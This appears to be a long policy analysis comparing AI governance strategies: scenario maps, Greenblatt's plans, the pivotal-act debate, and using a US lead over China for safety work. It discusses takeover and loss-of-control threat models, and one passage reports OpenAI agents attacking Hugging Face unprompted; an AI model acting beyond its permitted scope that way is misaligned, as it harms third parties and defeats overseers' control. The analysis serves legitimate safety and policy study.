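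Sullivan and Feldman want the government to pick the most likely world, test each policy against it, and then check how the policy would do in the most dangerous worlds. They don't claim to know which world is coming, and would have intelligence agencies watch for signs that the odds had changed. The method is sensible, but it can only catch mistakes about the questions it includes.

Two of the three questions, how hard it is to catch up and whether the main rival is trying, concern the lead, but the answers don't give its size. A yes-or-no answer on whether copying is easy also describes the present poorly. If ChinaTalk is right that following American labs halves China's lag, copying is somewhere between easy and hard. The question about superintelligence doesn't settle takeoff speed, because superintelligence that develops in one month and superintelligence that takes five years count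 as the same world.

### Alignment difficulty and timelines

Sullivan and Feldman accept that if superintelligence comes within reach, their map may need a new question about whether it would be beneficial or dangerous. That danger is central to *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), an earlier comparison of three strategies. Its choice among them depends on how hard it is to align AI with its developers' intentions and how soon transformative AI arrives. Martin, Bullock and Katzke define transformative AI as systems that could replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

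The first strategy, cooperative development, uses regulation and international agreements to keep responsible developers ahead while society adopts defenses. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and tries to win the race. A global moratorium slows or stops frontier development, mainly by controlling computing power, until it is safe to continue.

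The paper rates alignment difficulty from 1 to 10. At 1 to 3, today's training methods are enough. At 4 to 7, methods that are still experimental would work, such as tools for inspecting a model's internal processing. At 8 to 10, alignment needs fundamentally new ideas or is impossible. It calls timelines short if transformative AI is less than five years away, medium if it is five to 20 years away, and long beyond that.

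When alignment is very hard, Martin and colleagues favor a moratorium unless timelines are long. An AI that nobody can control is a disaster whoever builds it, so winning the race has no value, and they call it a "suicide race". When alignment is easier, misuse and hostile rivals are the larger dangers, so it matters who is ahead. Cooperative development works if there are years to write rules and install defenses. On short timelines, the temptation to race is too strong for cooperation to work, and they favor strategic advantage because a central project can decide quickly and keep dangerous systems out of circulation. But starting a national race decades too early would provoke rivals without securing the advantage.

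The exceptions are very short and very long timelines. If transformative AI arrived by 2027, about three years after they wrote, a moratorium would become attractive even if alignment were easy, because society would have had almost no time to prepare for misuse. If timelines are long enough, they prefer cooperative development no matter how hard alignment is, because researchers may find safer methods in the meantime.

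The chart behind these recommendations assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no preference among them. In practice, the authors consider cooperative development the easiest to enact and a moratorium the hardest. Cooperative development is also the easiest to abandon, because governments can tighten its rules step by step until they amount to a moratorium, while an arms race is hard to call off. The authors therefore suggest cooperative development as the default for people who are unsure.

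A commenter on the analysis objected that cooperative development and strategic advantage are the right choices only if alignment is almost certainly easy. The commenter argued that even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favor a moratorium, because humanity could lose everything if AI is misaligned, while a moratorium would mostly delay AI's benefits. The exception would be a moratorium likely to prevent beneficial AI forever.

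One author replied that the chart shows the best strategy for someone who knows how hard alignment is and when AI will arrive. He agreed that uncertainty would make a moratorium look better than it does on the chart. But he thought a half-successful moratorium would be the worst result if alignment is feasible, because careful developers would lose their lead and someone careless could build dangerous AI before anyone had defenses against it.

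Simple arithmetic shows how far this reply weakens the objection. Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 100 points and a successful moratorium loses five points in delayed benefits. If careful developers carry on, they cause a catastrophe if alignment is hard and lose nothing if it's easy. If a moratorium is certain to succeed, it is the better choice whenever the chance that alignment is hard is above 5 percent, as the commenter argued. Now suppose a moratorium can fail, and that failure leads to catastrophe if alignment is hard and a loss of 40 points if it's easy. If there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is hard, trying for a moratorium is worthwhile only if it has at least a 68 percent chance of success. If there is a 50 percent chance, a 31 percent chance of success is enough. The numbers are illustrative, but the commenter's conclusion clearly depends on how likely a moratorium is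 to succeed, as well as on how hard alignment is.

Martin and colleagues also discuss takeoff speed and the offense-defense balance, though neither is an axis of their chart. They find cooperative development safest in a slow takeoff and strategic advantage better suited to a fast one. A fast takeoff makes a moratorium more necessary, but a slow one gives governments more time to agree on it. Strategic advantage works better if attackers temporarily have an edge that the leading project could exploit. If attackers are likely to keep that edge, a moratorium looks better, because even a leading project could not rely on AI for defense.

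They come closest to combining speed with lead when they compare takeoff speed with how fast the technology spreads. If it spreads quickly compared with takeoff, no state gets far ahead, and ordinary deterrence might keep the peace without strong agreements. If takeoff is faster than the spread, some states get far ahead, the pressure to race grows, and binding agreements become more important.

The chart leaves these variables out because the authors expect them to correlate with the ones it includes. They argue that long timelines usually mean a slower takeoff, and that hard alignment favors attackers because it prevents people from building reliable defensive AI. They also argue that short timelines favor attackers, because a whole society takes longer to adopt a defense than one attacker takes to use a weapon. This last argument is the best of the three and is consistent with the effect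 of deployment delays.

The other two are weaker. A long wait before AI can do research implies slow progress up to that point but is only weak evidence about the speed afterward. If many more chips exist by then, a late takeoff could be faster than an early one. Easy alignment can help attackers too, since an AI that reliably does what its user intends will do so for a criminal unless someone prevents it.

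### Political will as a source of time

One can ask how much time the leading developers will have to work on alignment, rather than how hard it is. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) arranges plans by how much political will exists to reduce the risk. The following details come from an AI-generated abstract of the post.

Plan A requires strong international cooperation and provides about ten years for safety work during a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment. It would quickly hand over work to AI systems, and the result might be "janky". In Plan D, few people in the company support the effort, so a small team with limited computing power gets what safety research it can from the AI and prepares for a handover that is only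 plausibly safe. In Plan E, hardly anyone is trying, and the priority is to create political will.

Greenblatt's estimates of the chance that AI takes over range from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. But he recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, and thinks the staff and leaders of AI companies are especially important. This makes sense if Plan A is unlikely, because making the safest plan slightly more likely may reduce the risk less than improving a dangerous plan that the world is much more likely to follow. Someone who thought governments were close to an agreement could accept all of his risk estimates and still work on Plan A.

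In these plans, a lead is valuable because it gives the leader time before a careless rival catches up. Measured leads among companies run from a few weeks to about six months. The longest reach the lower part of Plan C's range, but many are too short even for that. The American lead over China is about six months, too short for Plan B unless the government can lengthen it. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not draw on American work. That would just reach Plan B's range, so better security might make the plan possible. The government would also have to keep American companies from using the extra time to race one another.

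The same lead allows less safety work in a fast takeoff, because people can't study new systems ten times faster when progress speeds up tenfold. AI systems might then do much of the safety work, but only if researchers can trust the results. Plan A addresses this by slowing the takeoff as well as providing more time. Greenblatt has since worked with the team behind the forecast *AI 2027* on a longer vision, also called Plan A. Zvi Mowshowitz presents it in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

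### Four scenarios rated by risk

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, compare four ways that governments might respond to AI. They regard loss of control as the default outcome if someone builds superintelligence soon, and they think solving alignment could take decades. They hold these views constant across the comparison rather than choosing a strategy for each set of assumptions.

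Of its four scenarios, "AI Governance to Avoid Extinction" favors Off Switch and Halt, in which countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide (the "off switch"), and later use them for a halt that might last decades. In US National Project, the US government races to build superintelligence so that it can control AI development everywhere. In Light-Touch, private companies remain in charge, much as today. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back because rivals threaten to disrupt any project that gets too far, as in MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction).

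Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four dangers. One is lock-in, where the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

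A national project rates low on misuse because it keeps powerful systems from spreading. It rates high on the other three dangers because it races toward AI that nobody knows how to align, alarms other nuclear powers, and would give one government control over the rest if it succeeded. To succeed, the project must hold its lead, avoid war, align the AI, and turn the AI's capability into a decisive advantage without abusing the power that brings.

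Light-Touch has the worst rating for misuse because companies would probably release very capable models openly. Barnett and Scher doubt that investment in defense could make up for this, since biological weapons appear much easier to build than to stop. They also consider the scenario unstable, because governments are unlikely to leave AI in private hands once it can produce new weapons of mass destruction.

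Threats of sabotage would slow everyone down without requiring much trust, but they could escalate into war. For the threats to work, states would have to see what their rivals are doing and disrupt a dangerous project before it gained a decisive advantage. Each project's security would need to keep out terrorists but let in rival states. States probably have good visibility into rival projects and good means of sabotaging them today, when frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but a change in training methods could remove both.

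Even if alignment turned out to be easy, a national project would still rate high on war and lock-in, though its rating for loss of control would fall. A halt has no high risk ratings. Light-Touch would improve more than a national project, keeping a high rating only for misuse, which depends on whether defenders can cope with biological attacks. On these ratings, someone who is optimistic about both alignment and biodefense therefore has little reason to prefer a halt to Light-Touch, the present arrangement.

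The table probably makes a halt look safer than an attempt to achieve one would be. Barnett and Scher say their ratings mostly follow from how they describe each scenario, and they describe a halt that countries have agreed on and can enforce. They list difficulty of implementation as a drawback, but it doesn't raise any of the four ratings, whereas the national project gets high ratings partly because it may fail. A fair comparison would also rate a halt that collapses after a few years or that slows only the careful developers, which is the half-successful moratorium that worried Martin and colleagues. Barnett and Scher partly allow for this by asking governments to build the off switch now and decide later whether to use it.

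### Which variables the maps include

Other groups work from detailed scenarios. RAND, an American policy research organization, has written eight about AGI, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has written five about advanced AI. Such scenarios let policymakers imagine how a policy would fare as events unfold. They are less useful for finding out which assumption matters, because they usually differ from each other in several ways at once.

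None of the four main works varies lead, takeoff speed and the offense-defense balance together.

| Work | Lead | Takeoff speed | Offense-defense balance | Other main variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman | Yes, through ease of copying and whether China races, but not its size | No, only whether superintelligence is possible | No | None |
| Martin and colleagues | Discussed through how fast technology spreads | Discussed, but tied to timelines in the chart | Discussed, but tied to alignment and timelines in the chart | Alignment difficulty, timelines |
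| Greenblatt | Yes, as months or years for safety work | Slowed under Plan A, not varied separately | No | Political will |
| Barnett and Scher | A condition for the national project | Affects whether sabotage can come in time | A reason to reject Light-Touch | Alignment difficulty, held at hard |

The omissions matter because one recommendation can cover situations that need different strategies. Martin and colleagues favor strategic advantage when alignment is easy and timelines are short. If the United States has a six-month lead and AI research continues at today's pace, it is six months of ordinary progress ahead, far too little to impose its will on a nuclear power. If its research speeds up tenfold, and the methods don't leak before China reaches the same threshold, it will be five years of ordinary progress ahead. That might be enough if AI can defeat China's nuclear deterrent. A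 national race would be pointless in the first case but might succeed in the second, even though alignment and timelines are the same in both.

Sullivan and Feldman's advice for World Three, to build resilience, has a similar problem. It is good advice if AI improves over several years and hospitals, utilities and governments can install new defenses as fast as attackers get new tools. But a fast takeoff would greatly widen any gap between attackers' tools and older defenses. Spending more on the same defenses would then do little good unless defenders could install them much faster or someone kept the newest AI away from attackers.

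## Unilateral intervention by the leading project

The leading project could use its own AI to shut down all the others, to keep dangerous AI out of careless hands. This is the narrower meaning of "pivotal act". Its supporters argue that nothing else would work if certain premises are true, not that it is attractive.

### The case for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky made the best-known case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Put in order, the premises are:

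1. Soon after one project can build AI powerful enough to destroy the world, others will be able to as well, and at least one of them will build an AI that it can't control.
2. Persuasion, law and treaties will not stop all of these projects in time.
3. No defense can absorb a single failure, because one uncontrolled superintelligence would defeat everyone else.
4. For a short time, the leading project has an AI that it can control and that is strong enough to stop the others.

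If all four hold, the leader should stop the other projects while it still can.

Yudkowsky expected that two years after the first actor could destroy the world, five others could too, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, which lets weaker and weaker actors build AGI. If every powerful actor held back, that would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. He therefore thinks a treaty among the leading labs would not be enough. He thinks good defenses would not be enough either, since losing to a superintelligence could mean everyone on Earth dies in the same second, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake.

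The leader's AI has to be strong as well as controllable because, in Yudkowsky's view, there are no "pivotal weak acts", in which an AI too weak to be dangerous stops all rival projects. People can't stop those projects themselves today, since the rivals are about as capable as they are. An AI that could do it for them would have to do things they can't work out for themselves, and an AI that powerful is safe only if its design keeps it safe. An AI that posted scientifically literate arguments on social media would be less dangerous, but it wouldn't stop a careless lab from destroying the world six months later.

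Yudkowsky's example of a strong enough act is "burn all GPUs", which *AGI Ruin* explicitly says is not a proposal. Tiny machines would have to search the world for chips, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He chose the example because it slightly overstates the power that a real pivotal act would need, and because he expected every real candidate to be politically unacceptable. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, by asking whether a method could align an AI capable of shutting down every GPU. Many proposals fail because the AI would be either too weak for the task or too powerful for the method to align.

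He didn't expect the leader to have a suitable AI. He would have accepted one with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought existing techniques were not on course to produce even that. He argued that survival requires a pivotal act, without predicting that one would succeed.

### What each premise needs

A fast takeoff supports the claim that law will be too slow, and offense dominance supports the claim that no defense can contain the damage from a failure.

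To intervene unilaterally, the leading project needs a large lead in both capability and time. Its AI must be able to overpower rivals, and the project must have time to build, check and use it. A fast takeoff can turn a modest lead into a large gap in capability, but it doesn't give the leader more time. Whether the leader can control its AI depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which is not one of this report's three variables.

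Unilateral intervention requires a large lead, but the claim that rivals will soon build dangerous AI is most convincing when the lead is short. Both conditions can hold if the lead is long enough for the leader to intervene but too short for it to simply wait. The measured leads between companies are short, which supports the claim that rivals will catch up but makes it harder to believe that the leader could finish intervening before they do. Even a project six months ahead would have to align its AI, become confident that the alignment had worked, and stop all other projects within those six months.

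### When waiting would be fatal

A pivotal act is preemptive because it stops a rival's AI before anyone turns it on. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, a forum analysis of Yudkowsky's argument, identifies three properties of war between AI systems that bear on whether preemption is necessary.

- **Offense dominance:** if defense were at least as easy as attack, building defenses would make as much sense as striking first.
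- **Intelligence outweighs material advantage:** a slightly smarter AI can beat an opponent with far more resources. In a battle between two fleets of drones, for example, one could ask how many extra drones the less intelligent AI would need to make up for its worse tactics.
- **Low material startup costs:** an attacker can develop the weapon cheaply. Nuclear weapons favor offense, but they need scarce uranium and a difficult development process, which has helped to limit them to about nine countries. If anyone could make one from household materials, a ban would have little hope.

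According to the analysis, preemption becomes necessary if some way of fighting favors either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and is also cheap or easy to hide.

The argument fails if no such way of fighting exists and takeoff is decentralized, meaning that the strongest AI is never far ahead of the next strongest. Many roughly aligned AI systems could then defeat an attack by the strongest one, as long as they didn't collude with each other. But if a small edge in intelligence is enough to win, the defenders would lose even if they were only slightly behind, however many projects there were.

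According to the analysis, the conditions for preemption will probably hold, because defenders have to be safe against every kind of attack the attacker might choose. Even if they were safe today, the next generation of AI might find new weapons within months.

A reader objected that Russia could also choose how to attack Ukraine, and still failed to defeat it. The analysis replies that aggressors usually want to conquer their targets rather than annihilate them, and that Russia could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons. It also suggests that people mostly remember evenly matched conflicts, because one-sided ones end quickly or never start. These replies only partly answer the objection. An attacker that can choose how to attack will use its best option, but that option may not be good enough. As the analysis notes, German submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping in the Atlantic during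 the First World War, but winning there would not have meant winning the war.

If no quick attack worked, a more intelligent AI could still spend months or years gathering money and other resources before attacking. That would also be dangerous, but people would have time to notice.

Even where preemption is necessary, it doesn't have to come from a single company. The analysis allows for a pivotal act by one project, a state or a coalition of states.

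### Critch's two replies

Critch and Yudkowsky disagree about who should act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after someone builds a safe AGI, one of them will probably cause extinction. But he denies that the first project should shut the others down by force. He argues that the project will probably develop other surprising capabilities well before AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI, so the project doesn't have to do everything itself.

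Critch thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm even if the lab never attempts it. The lab has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and other institutions stop wanting to work with it. As the lab grows, longer-serving staff start to distrust new colleagues with more conventional views. Once the lab has a powerful technology, staff feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Competitors learn of the plan from people who change jobs. They then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to get ahead. A slow takeoff leaves more time for these harms to develop.

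He thinks humanity should have the ability to disable dangerous hardware in emergencies, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or a country is developing one unsafely. He objects only to AGI companies planning to build that ability.

One commenter replied that people support pivotal acts because they are much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions, not because they are making a logical mistake. Calling something the United Nations' job doesn't help anyone who can't get the United Nations to care. Another commenter described a tradeoff between technical and political ability. A group would need no political support if it could build an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement, and no special technology if it already ruled the world. Realistic plans need some of each. This tradeoff explains the disagreement well, because the less someone expects from politics, the more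 powerful an AI their plan requires.

Critch's second reply, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees with Yudkowsky that every act strong enough to work is dangerous, and treats this as a reason for no single actor to try one. It proposes a pivotal process instead, which wouldn't change the whole world at once or require any lab to recruit developers who think like "villains". Critch expects that attempting such a process would be safer and more practical than attempting such an act, but he doesn't predict that it would succeed.

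In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that Critch's example, an "AI immune system", sounded less frightening only because it was vague, and that nobody could judge whether it was less scary until Critch made a more specific proposal. He argued that somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and use force against countries that refused. He asked who would control that force, and whether the resulting world dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such measures are.

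Yudkowsky is right about the example. A network that disables rogue AI everywhere needs intrusive monitoring and a way to handle false alarms, and another commenter wondered what it would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia. But his answer is about the finished system, while much of Critch's argument is about how it gets built. States that negotiate such a system can limit its powers and share control of it, which they can't do if a company imposes it on them. Yudkowsky's answer also doesn't reduce the harm from planning an act. Critch, however, gives little reason to think that enough governments would agree in time.

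### Comparing the odds

Christiano compares a pivotal act with policy more directly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees with Yudkowsky that preventing dangerous AI through policy is hard, and that governments have failed at easier kinds of coordination. But he argues that a pivotal act also has poor odds, since it requires building an AI that might destroy the world. Choosing it over policy takes extreme confidence that policy will fail, and Christiano doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that confident. He also points out that a lab powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could dictate a new world order. States would be right to see such a lab as a threat to their existence, and he expects them to respond strongly.

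Suppose, for illustration, that the leader has a 30 percent chance of controlling its AI and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of stopping everyone else. Intervention would then have a 15 percent chance of working, and a treaty with a 20 percent chance of working would be the better choice.

The leader could also try for the treaty and keep the act in reserve. If the two don't affect each other, the chance that one of them works is 32 percent. Critch argues that they do, because rivals who fear the act are less likely to cooperate. With these numbers, the reserve plan does more harm than good only if it cuts the treaty's chance from 20 percent to below about 6 percent. A smaller drop would be enough if fear also sped up the race and left less time for alignment. Critch's objection is serious, but its strength depends on the size of these effects, which he doesn't estimate.

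### What happens after the act

In the forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon complains that people now use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Arbital keeps the definition narrow because people could otherwise call almost any convenient research pivotal. For example, a paper on unemployed truck drivers might qualify because unemployment could slow economic growth, strain relations between countries and so worsen an arms race. Arbital treats even a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

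The argument also needs a fifth premise, that the leader can turn the time it gains into lasting safety. Arbital insists on a lasting difference. Destroying the world's chips would only cause a delay, because people could make more. In the discussion of Raemon's post, a defender of pivotal acts explained that a six-year delay counts only if someone has a plan that will succeed within six years or the actor can extend the delay for as long as necessary. A project that stops its rivals but can't solve alignment would have to suppress them indefinitely.

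Another commenter wanted to drop the term "pivotal act" because it encourages people to look for heroic actions. Nuclear power plants are safe mainly because engineers add many layers of protection and keep failures from spreading. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but most safety doesn't come from such interventions. The defender replied that we can't tell from a general rule about complex systems whether AGI is an exception. That is true, and the most likely reason it would be one is offense dominance. Layers of protection work when people can survive one failure and repair the damage, and those who argue for a pivotal act deny that this would be possible with AGI.

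### Removing one premise at a time

If rivals are many years behind, or can control the AI they build, the leader doesn't need to attack them to prevent extinction. It can use its lead to work on safety and share what it learns. A rival with a controllable AI could still be hostile, but stopping it would be an attempt to win a power struggle, which needs a different justification. That justification applies more naturally to a state than to a company.

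Even if persuasion and law can work in time, somebody still has to stop reckless projects, but governments can then do it together, which makes Critch's pivotal process the better choice. Under that process, the leading company would supply evidence of the danger, and public institutions would hold the emergency powers.

If defenders can survive a failure, the leader should help them prepare and act only against AI that proves hostile. One commenter on *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* suggested intervening once people can tell that an AI is hostile but before it has the resources to do much harm. This could work even if attackers have a moderate advantage. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* noted that a safe leading AI starts ahead and may increase its lead, although caution could slow it down. Christiano likewise expects aligned AI to use up many of the opportunities that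 an unaligned AI would need to grow.

If the leader cannot control its powerful AI, using it would cause the disaster that the intervention was meant to prevent. If the AI is controllable but too weak, the leader's attack on its rivals, perhaps including a nuclear power, would fail. Either way, the remaining option is for everyone to stop building such powerful AI, as Barnett and Scher recommend. Anyone who believes that law and treaties will be too slow to achieve this has no good option left, and Yudkowsky was close to this position in 2022.

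If Christiano is right about takeoff, the leader is less likely to have an AI that is both controllable and strong enough to intervene alone. He expects AI to speed up alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, which improves the chance of control. But he expects AI to improve gradually, so by the time one system could overpower everyone, earlier systems would already have transformed research and development outside the leading project. The leader would then face rivals and governments with powerful AI of their own. Even so, he sees a real chance of AI going from having a large impact to transforming the world within months, so a gradual takeoff might still be too fast for treaties.

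## Holding a national lead and spending it on safety

A government that doubts any company can stop every rival project, or should try, can take the less drastic option of keeping its own country ahead. It would guard the models and chips that provide the lead, slow down when AI becomes dangerous, and make the AI safe before rivals catch up. The lead will eventually run out, so the government also needs a settlement with its rivals before then.

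The strategy works only if the government can tell how large its lead is, the lead survives theft and copying, and the lead is long enough for the safety work. The government must also be able to use the lead to reach a settlement without starting a war.

### From widening the lead to slowing the leader

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an early version of this strategy in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that American labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them. He wanted the labs to secure their work and expected the government to take charge through a national project. He argued that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, but that a country two years ahead could spend part of its lead on extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion. In his plan, once an American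 victory was clear, the United States would offer China a deal. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, secure its supply chain, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would then use AI to gain military superiority, and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. Aschenbrenner's essays treat a lead partly as time for safety work, whereas Amodei's essay discusses it mainly as bargaining power.

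Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) estimated that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do so, they would have to cut off the two channels that let Chinese labs keep up: access to restricted chips and distillation of American models. Federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is possible because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

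Anthropic would benefit commercially from limits on its Chinese competitors, so its estimate needs an independent check. IFP, a think tank, infers an American lead of about 13 months from the country's advantage in computing power, and ChinaTalk draws on this calculation for its figure for the lead without copying. The calculation supports the low end of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would probably also require the gap in computing power to keep growing.

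Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) changed the strategy by asking the leader to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He had seen little point in earlier proposals for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

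The essay proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the companies would need an antitrust waiver to agree on limits, and cooperation with China could range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

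Amodei still wants to keep the American lead, so its size limits how far the democracies can slow down on their own. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that his follow-up essay in November put the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. Unless the lead is at least 12 months, it cannot by itself provide the year or two he hopes for.

The New Indian Express objects that the plan asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States can do both if export controls and better security slow China by more than pacing slows the United States, but Beijing is unlikely to see that as joint restraint. The state-run Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

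### How much delay the proposals provide

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

These periods differ from the time they add before dangerous AI arrives. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, gives estimates from the group's model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). All are medians with wide uncertainty.

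| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day waiting period for every model improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the same delay "very substantial". It may well be for a company whose competitors are only a few months away, but it does very little as a way of spending the national lead on safety.

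Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also finds the 14 days wholly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where driving slightly slower doesn't help and the driver has to stop. The comparison is fair if nobody can tell how close the danger is. But if evaluators can detect the danger in advance, slowing down gives them more time to do so.

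### A six-month lead as a budget

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, about the lead Epoch AI's index shows. The time available starts when the United States could build an AI that is too dangerous to use without more safety work, and ends when China could build one too. Suppose also that Chinese labs gain a month by copying American work, that the US government needs a month to recognize the danger and make every American company stop, and that negotiating a settlement takes two months once the AI is safe. That leaves two months for the safety work.

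All figures in the table are in months. The deductions are illustrative.

| Case | Lead | Theft and copying | Internal delay | Settlement | Left for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More copying | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Slower government | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Harder negotiations | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| China steals a month-old model | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 too few |
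| IFP's lead without distillation | 13 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Top of Anthropic's range | 24 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| Top of Anthropic's range, but China steals a month-old model | 24 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 2 too few |

In the starting case, two extra months on any one item use up all the time left for safety work, and the government may not know it has happened. A ChinaTalk estimate adds two months to the measured American lead because American labs often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. If that guess is wrong, the error is as large as the whole allowance for safety work.

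Theft can cut China's lag to the age of the stolen model, however far behind China was before, so better export controls can't replace better security. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal it overnight. He cites a 2024 RAND study and warns that American labs are not on track to keep out a determined state. He counts this in favor of pacing, since a slower schedule gives the labs time to improve their security.

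Ordinary copying through distillation may be getting harder. Anthropic reports early evidence that new safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that a lab can hide a model's reasoning but not the files the model edits or the tests it runs on a customer's computer. Chinese labs can therefore still learn from how American models do software engineering, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

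A government could shorten the settlement stage by negotiating while the safety work continues. Aschenbrenner's plan allows less of this, because the offer comes only once American victory is clear. Internal delay could easily exceed a month. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposes slowing down and says that "whoever wins AI wins". American companies are also much closer to one another than to China, so none of them can use the national lead for safety unless the others stop too.

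### Making the lead last longer

If China keeps up its pace, slowing down provides no more delay than stopping. A country with a six-month lead can stop for six months before China catches up, or work at half speed for 12 months and make six months of progress in that time. Either way, it can delay reaching any given capability by at most six months without China getting there first. Working at half speed does let researchers study newer models as they go, which is useful if Amodei is right that they learn more from stronger models.

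But China might not keep up its pace. ChinaTalk argues that when American labs hold their models back for six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from. If Chinese progress fell by half when American labs stopped, a six-month lead would last 12 months. The benefit would probably be smaller at first, because Chinese labs could keep learning from already released American models.

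Parrack mainly argues that the real American advantage is computing power rather than a research lead of a few months. He estimates that the US has nine times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Since research speed grows more slowly than the number of chips, the American lab might do research 1.9 times as fast as its rival at equal capability. It could then run at about 53 percent of full speed and still keep pace.

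But copying probably cancels much of this benefit today, so the argument is much stronger if the United States first stops its work from leaking. Parrack also considers the possibility that China pools its chips and the United States can't. A single Chinese project could then have nearly as much computing power as the leading American company, even though China has far less in total than the United States.

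Parrack notes that even if China caught up in capability, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. This is reassuring if the contest depends on numbers. But some arguments for a pivotal act assume that a slightly smarter AI can defeat a much larger force, in which case having more AI workers would not make up for falling behind in capability.

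### Acting without a deal

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, compares several uses of a lead. In its recommended Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the group's announcement. The scenario also describes what the United States could do without such a deal. Its labels for these plans are similar to Greenblatt's, but it gives its own details.

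Plan C is to "burn the lead". The United States pauses for a few months during the intelligence explosion to work on alignment and on ways to control the AI, without sabotaging China or obtaining a verified agreement. The plan uses the six months available for safety work, which has to succeed before the lead runs out.

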